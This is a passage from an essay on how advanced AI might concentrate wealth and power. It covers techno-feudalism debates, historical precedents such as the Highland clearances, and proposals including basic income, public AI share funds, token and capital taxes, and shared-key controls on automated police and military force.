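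Others have defended the feudal comparison. The political theorist Jodi Dean, quoted in *Technofeudalism reviewed by Geert Lovink* (Lovink 2024), argues that force and domination have grown so strong that it makes no sense to imagine free and equal people meeting in a labour market. *Same as It Ever Was*, her reply to Morozov in New Left Review, defends feudal analogies as insights into what capitalism may be becoming. The French economist Cédric Durand was still answering Morozov's criticisms in December 2025, in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (Durand 2025). He also responds there to Frédéric Lordon, who fears that attacking techno-feudalism distracts people from the need to break with capitalism itself.

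Much of this argument is about what to call today's platforms, which doesn't settle anything about advanced AI. In the Marxist sense, both feudalism and capitalism are ways of living off other people's work. A fully automated economy would be neither, because its owners would live off machines. Feudalism in the political sense could still apply if companies came to judge and police the people on their land. Morozov's more modest alternative is therefore useful. He suggests asking whether particular features of feudalism are returning, such as private control of powers that used to belong to the state.

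### Barons and overlapping powers

In *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020), the American writer Joel Kotkin uses the comparison to divide society into four classes: oligarchs, mostly from technology and finance; a "clerisy" of academics, officials and journalists who shape opinion; a "yeomanry" of small property owners and businesses; and modern serfs, who own almost nothing. The oligarchs and serfs correspond to the top and bottom tiers of the AI scenario, and much of the clerisy would belong to the protected class. The yeomanry has no counterpart in that scenario. Its members are independent because they own a shop or a farm, and their numbers would shrink if machines owned by others could do the same work more cheaply.

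Kotkin applied the idea to AI in October 2026, in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future*. He compares the leaders of technology companies and the politicians they deal with to the barons and King John, and says that elected leaders in the West are not in charge. Part of his evidence is the claim that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than countries such as Italy or Canada, which repeats the mistake of comparing a company's market value with what a country produces or spends in a year. The comparison with the barons is also imperfect because they had castles and knights to resist the king, while the American government has been able to cut off access to a leading AI model.

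A former head of a San Francisco business group told Kotkin that chief executives go along with their employees' politics because they fear the employees. A baron also had to keep his followers content. If AI replaced the employees, executives would no longer face this restraint, and the comparison with barons would become less accurate.

The international relations theorist Hedley Bull made a different medieval comparison in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He imagined a "new medievalism", in which states shared authority with other bodies and none of them was supreme. In the Middle Ages a ruler shared power with vassals below him and with the pope and the Holy Roman Emperor above. Bull looked for signs of a return to this system, including regional unions, the break-up of states, private violence across borders, and powerful international organisations. He concluded that states had not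 yet lost their central place.

Bull's version needs neither serfs nor lords who depend on them, so Carvalho's objection doesn't affect it. It fits the patchwork of private lordships best. A resident of a company-run city might obey the company on security, an AI arbitrator in business disputes and Washington on tax, with no agreement about which of them had final authority. It doesn't fit a government that has merged with its AI companies, since that would concentrate authority instead of dividing it.

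### Closer precedents

Carvalho thinks the closest precedent is what colonial rule did to indigenous societies. Colonial governments took land and children, suppressed rituals and political institutions, and left many communities unable to live in the old way or to succeed in the new one. Where settlers wanted land much more than labour, as in most of Australia, they treated the people already living there as an obstacle. This is a better comparison than the medieval manor for people whose labour AI has made unnecessary.

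Colonialism also illustrates Carvalho's fear that people could lose abilities as well as jobs. If an AI program writes better code than 85 per cent of programmers, and fewer students learn to program as a result, the same program might outperform 95 per cent of the next generation without improving. Employers would then automate more, and young people would see fewer adults with skills worth copying. This loop is plausible, but Carvalho shows only that it could happen. The colonial comparison also overlooks that citizens of today's democracies can vote, which colonised peoples could rarely do in the country that ruled them.

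Private rule can exist inside a modern state, as it did in company towns. The railway-carriage maker George Pullman owned the homes of many of his workers near Chicago. In the depression of 1893 and 1894 his company cut their wages but not their rents, and they went on strike. Federal troops helped to defeat the strike, but in 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the housing. Government had thus both protected the company's power and limited it. But Pullman still needed workers, and an owner who used robots instead would not face strikes.

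Japan's samurai are a better guide to what might happen to the protected class. With their families they made up roughly 6 per cent of the population, and most lived on hereditary stipends. After the revolution of 1868 conscripts replaced them as warriors, and in 1876 the government converted their stipends into bonds and banned most of them from wearing swords. A large samurai revolt failed the following year. Many samurai nevertheless did well as officials, teachers or policemen, because Japan was modernising and needed educated people. Doctors and lawyers who lost their privileges to AI might not find similar demand for their skills.

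The Scottish Highlands may be the best comparison, because the same landowners went from needing their people to not needing them. Clan chiefs once valued tenants for military service as well as rent. After defeating the Jacobite rising of 1745, the British government disarmed the clans and abolished the chiefs' private courts. Sheep farmers later offered far higher rents than the tenants could pay. Between about 1807 and 1821, managers of the Sutherland estate removed thousands of people from the inland valleys. They resettled many on small coastal plots, and others emigrated.

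Sheep could not replace people in every kind of work, so the evicted tenants could still fish, join the army or find jobs in Glasgow and Canada. Their descendants also gained political power. In the 1880s small tenants in the Highlands refused to pay rent and fought with police, and the reform of 1884 gave many of them the vote. In 1886, about seventy years after the Sutherland evictions, Parliament gave them secure tenure and fair rents.

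## Measures proposed to keep power spread

Highland tenants won secure tenure only after landlords had evicted thousands of them. Most proposals for advanced AI try to protect people before they are harmed. Some would replace lost wages, others would change who owns the machines, who pays for the state or who can use AI, and a few would limit what automated police and armies can do. Economists have studied the income proposals most closely, but people can have a good income without having any power.

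### Basic income

A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, so someone whose job disappeared could still pay the rent. Finland tried a version in 2017 and 2018, paying 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports that recipients in experiments have generally felt more secure and worked about as much as before. No country has adopted a basic income permanently.

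The experiments mostly test whether people would stop working, which would hardly matter under full automation. They can't show whether a government would keep paying people it no longer needed. Drago and Laine doubt it would, because the money would come largely from AI companies, and a country that taxed those companies to support its people might fall behind one that didn't.

Even a democracy with plenty of oil money can cut such a payment. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor, facing a large deficit, cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Voters then elected a governor who promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has usually approved a smaller one.

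Inflation can also shrink a payment without any vote. In 2010 Iran cut its fuel subsidies and began to pay almost every citizen 455,000 rials a month. It then kept the amount unchanged for years while rising prices destroyed most of its value. In a fast-growing economy, even a payment that keeps up with prices can fall far behind other incomes. If a basic income starts at 20 per cent of national income and grows by 2 per cent a year while the economy grows by 20 per cent, it will fall to 4 per cent of national income after ten years. Growiec and his co-authors therefore discuss linking it to total output or to the amount of capital. The link would help only as long as the government couldn't easily remove it.

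### Shares in the AI companies

Ownership would give people a claim on profits that doesn't depend on each year's budget. The most far-reaching proposal is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced on 18 June 2026. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote with them and pay everyone a dividend.

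Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* describes a proposed tax on companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics. A company that also did other business would have to split off its AI business within 90 days.

Sanders's office puts the fund's value at $7 trillion at June's valuations and suggests paying out 5 per cent a year, or $350 billion. That is about $1,020 each if shared equally among about 343 million Americans. The table keeps the 5 per cent payout and the population the same, leaves out running costs, and varies the rest.

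| Public stake | Value of the companies | Fund | Yearly dividend per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | As in June 2026 | $7 trillion | $1,020 |
| 50% | Half as much | $3.5 trillion | $510 |
| 50% | Ten times as much | $70 trillion | $10,200 |
| 5% | As in June 2026 | $0.7 trillion | $102 |

None of these amounts would replace a wage. A dividend of $30,000 would require a fund of about $206 trillion, almost thirty times the one Sanders proposes. Norway's oil fund already holds about fifteen times as much per inhabitant as his would.

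Paying the dividend could also reduce the public's voting power. Young AI companies usually reinvest their profits rather than pay shareholders, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise cash. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, half of the holding would be gone in about fourteen years, whatever happened to the share price. Sanders could avoid this by having the fund vote for cash dividends, but the companies would then invest more slowly.

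A commission of seven would cast the fund's votes. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, subject to Senate approval. A president with a loyal Congress could fill the commission with allies, who would hold half the votes in the country's leading AI companies. Oil seems to have started harming democracy when governments took the profits for themselves, and the fund would similarly bring AI profits under public control. The dividend makes this less worrying, because voters would notice if it stopped.

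Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a related objection in a post that Leddy quotes. He argues that a government can't be neutral if it owns part of the AI companies it buys from, investigates and can prosecute. He also points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the state already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners.

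Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies offshore. An existing company that had already handed over the shares could not recover them by leaving. Founders of new companies would have more reason to start abroad, since they would lose half their equity soon after succeeding.

Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69 per cent supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. But this support may not affect how people vote, since hardly any Americans named AI as the country's most important issue in the April poll mentioned earlier.

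The companies have offered much less. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman for leading AI companies to give 5 per cent of their equity to American public funds. On the assumptions in the table, that would pay each person about $102 a year. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic promised in October to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, if its stockholders approved. At the company's value earlier in the year, close to $1 trillion, the stake would be worth about $50 billion. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give each American about $7.

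Anthropic has not promised to pay individuals, and it plans to set up the fund as a limited-liability company inside its own business. Unlike a charitable foundation, such a company doesn't have to spend 5 per cent of its assets each year, and it can disclose less, so Anthropic would decide how much the public receives.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less confrontational way to build a public fund, closer to buying equity than seizing it. Companies that accept large research grants, public computing power or government contracts would give up 1 to 5 per cent of their equity in return. The design is untested, and a company rich enough to do without public support could refuse.

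The US government has been acquiring shares in companies for itself. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies, with 15 deals completed, four partly completed and 22 only announced. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses the same count and so overstates how far this has gone. Congress has not authorised a general fund, and citizens have no individual claim on any of the shares. These purchases could make the government less dependent on taxpayers without giving anyone else more power.

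### Taxes on capital that can move

Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital. They think redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. But taxing capital would slow growth more than it does now, since growth would come mainly from building more machines. They therefore recommend relying partly on inheritance tax. People tend to care less about their heirs' money than their own, so taxing large bequests should do less to discourage saving than taxing people's own capital.

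The greater difficulty is that automated capital can move abroad to avoid tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. With a 5 per cent return, the low-tax country takes most of a decade to accumulate twice as much capital as the high-tax one. With a 100 per cent return, it takes less than a year. Today a factory also needs skilled workers nearby, but a robot factory could operate almost anywhere with power and materials, perhaps even at sea or in space.

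Governments could keep capital from moving to low-tax countries by agreeing on a common tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals, and dozens have since written it into law. But in 2025, after the United States threatened retaliation, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from the tax's main rules. Trammell and Patel fear that agreement will get harder, because a country that attracted most of the world's capital could outgrow all the countries that wanted to punish it.

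Owners can't move land to escape a tax, but a land tax can't raise more than landowners earn. The roughly 5 per cent of world income that goes to natural resources might pay for a basic safety net but would do little to reduce extreme inequality.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure and bill for use. A 10 per cent tax would add 10 cents to each dollar of token charges. The money would go to the country where the customer was, not the one where the machines were, so a country such as Greece could collect the tax without having an AI company of its own.

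Under the proposed token tax, the cloud company that runs the model would check the reported number of tokens against its own records. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort inspectors would examine the model itself. The first two methods don't work reliably yet. A business could avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers.

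A more basic gap is that the proposal exempts AI sold by one business to another, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no tax on the AI it bought. The tax would fall mainly on final consumers, so it would do little to discourage companies from replacing staff.

Powerful countries might also block a token tax. In June 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* suggests that a large bloc such as the EU could resist such pressure better than one country acting alone.

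### Which policies would still work after full automation

In September 2026, Growiec and colleagues compared these policies in a single framework. They treat production as a combination of hardware (such as chips, robots and factories) and instructions from people or AI software. Neither is much use without the other, so whichever is scarcer earns more.

Instructions remain scarce and keep a substantial share of income if people must still supply some of them. If AI can supply all of them, instructions become abundant and hardware becomes the bottleneck. For example, suppose hardware and instructions each start with half of all income and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If hardware then grows tenfold and instructions a thousandfold, hardware's share rises to 99 per cent, leaving 1 per cent for workers and software owners combined.

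The policies that most dependably reduce income inequality in that world are universal basic capital, which gives everyone an equal share in the capital itself, and a basic income that is funded by a capital tax and grows with capital income. A token tax helps at first, but in the framework its effect fades because software's share of income shrinks towards zero. Consumption taxes help during the transition but would miss resources that AI systems use for their own purposes.

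The verdict on token taxes may be too harsh. The framework separates software from hardware, but the price of a token also has to cover the chips and electricity used to produce it. A percentage tax on token sales would therefore capture some of the income that goes to hardware.

In the framework, basic income alone does not change the absolute gap between people's incomes, so its effect depends on who pays for it. If one person has an income of £10,000 and another has £90,000, giving each of them £10,000 leaves the gap at £80,000, although it reduces the ratio between their incomes from nine to five.

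A high enough capital tax could produce the same incomes as an equal division of capital, but it would distribute power differently because a few people would still own the machines. Growiec and colleagues expect these owners to hide income, move capital abroad and lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. Giving everyone shares would remove much of that problem, provided people couldn't sell them. Russia gave almost every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply to people who were building large fortunes.

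The framework makes no numerical forecasts and assumes that AI remains under human control and that governments can enforce their policies. It also measures inequality, which is only part of the problem. For instance, if foreigners own a country's AI, inequality within that country can fall because fewer of its people are rich.

### Wider access to AI

Governments could try to keep people economically useful for longer instead of sharing the proceeds of AI. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive before they build AI that replaces them. Later, when few people could compete with machines, everyone would have AI that served their own interests. Drago and Laine compare this to the personal computer, which gave individuals and new companies a technology that had mostly belonged to large organisations.

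An advanced model may need a data centre to run, so giving everyone a copy of the software would achieve little if a few companies owned the hardware. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested giving each person a share of an AI system's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. If most people rented theirs out, the scheme would resemble a basic income whose value rose and fell with the price of computing.

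Claims on computing power could also give citizens back something like the power to strike. If citizens controlled access to half of a country's data-centre capacity, they could threaten to withdraw it. But they would need real control over the machines. If their claims were only entries in a database run by the data-centre owner, they would give citizens no more leverage than a welfare payment does.

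The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Growiec and colleagues describe, proposes limiting total production of chips and robots. Governments would auction tradable permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens. Collecting payment before production would make evasion harder, but a country that ignored the limit could gain a large advantage.

Competition policy would help customers more than workers. In September 2025 an American judge who had found Google's search monopoly illegal banned exclusive distribution deals, including those for its Gemini AI app, and ordered the company to share some search data with rivals. He did not break up the company. Rules like these can prevent one AI company from controlling every route to the public, and suppliers that have to compete can't easily impose harsh terms on a customer. But if competition makes AI cheaper, AI would probably replace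 workers sooner, as with the graduates Tholen describes.

The main argument against spreading AI widely is that dangerous abilities would spread too. A model that helps a small laboratory develop vaccines might also help someone create a pandemic. Drago and Laine take this seriously, partly because they think a disaster would lead to demands for central control. They want governments to strengthen defences first, by screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing sewage for new diseases and using AI to repair insecure software.

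Supporters of wide access hope that several imperfect defences would together make disaster very unlikely. If four defences each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, one attack in 10,000 would get through. But with 10,000 attempts, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Wide access is therefore much easier to justify for a system that tutors children than for one that can design viruses, and it would be a mistake for policy to treat them alike.

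### Checks on automated force

None of these measures would be secure if a ruler could use machines to take everything back. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, so some proposals try to make machines that can refuse too. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue for "law-following AI", which would refuse to act illegally even for its owner or the government. A robot police force built this way would not fire on a peaceful crowd if the law forbade it.

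This has the same weakness as machines built to protect property, since whoever can change the law or the software can change what the machines obey. Control could instead require several people. Suppose five officials from different institutions each held a digital key, and the machines needed three of the five keys before they could act against civilians. If each official had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to an unlawful order, and they decided independently, the order would go through about 6 per cent of the time. If one person appointed all five, they would probably not decide independently. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the machines had no hidden way around the keys.

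Elected bodies can keep the police from acquiring or using robots capable of force. Since 2022 a California law has required police to get approval from their local governing body for military equipment, including remotely controlled vehicles. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme situations. They reversed the decision a week later, after protests. The episode shows that local voters can restrain automated force while they still have influence, but a city council has no authority over a national army.

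Trammell and Patel raise the possibility that people could keep power through their ability to cause damage, even if nobody needed their work. They would like that ability to be large enough to earn people a say but too small to bring down society. It is hard to see how anyone could keep it within those limits. Such a threat would also benefit the peaceful majority less than small groups willing to carry it out.

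### The timing problem

By December 2026 governments had enacted few of these measures in a form designed for advanced AI.

| Problem | Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost wages | Basic income | Tried in experiments, but no permanent national scheme |
| Concentrated ownership | Public fund for AI shares | Only proposed in the United States; oil-based funds exist elsewhere |
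| State revenue | Capital taxes | In force in many countries, but no progressive global tax |
| State revenue | Token taxes | Only proposed |
| Unequal access | Competition law | In force, with limited remedies so far |
| Unequal access | Claims on computing power, or permits that fund a dividend | Only proposed |
| Automated force | Legal limits on police and military systems | Partly enacted, with large exemptions |
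| Automated force | Shared digital keys for police and military machines | Only proposed |

Waiting is risky because the majority's bargaining power may disappear before the need for action becomes obvious. In Restrepo's model, a general strike reduces output by labour's share of income. Suppose computers could already do as much work as everyone combined, and their capacity doubled every year. A strike would then reduce output by half today, by about 11 per cent after three years and by less than 2 per cent after six. If a campaign took six years to win a law, its threat to strike would be much weaker by the end.

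A 2026 essay in The New Republic argues that AI may also prevent such a campaign from forming. Displaced programmers and paralegals don't share a workplace and an employer as factory workers did, and companies aren't training successors to join them. As a reason for some hope, the essay cites research suggesting that an idea can spread to a majority once 10 per cent of people are committed to it. That research used computer simulations of social networks, which are a weak basis for predicting a political movement.

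Governments could pass laws now that take effect later. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* suggests delaying its proposed tax until AI profits reach a transformative level, and calls for legislation before governments lose the incentive to pass it. Companies that doubt they will ever earn such profits have less reason to oppose the law today. If the profits arrive, the companies will have the motive and the money to seek repeal, so the law would need protection from repeal by a simple parliamentary majority.

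Constitutional protection risks locking in the wrong rules, because nobody yet knows which ones will work. For instance, a guaranteed share of software profits for everyone could be nearly worthless if Growiec and his co-authors are right that the income will go to hardware owners. A guaranteed share of all capital income would be safer, and voters could let later governments adjust the tax rates and the method of payment.
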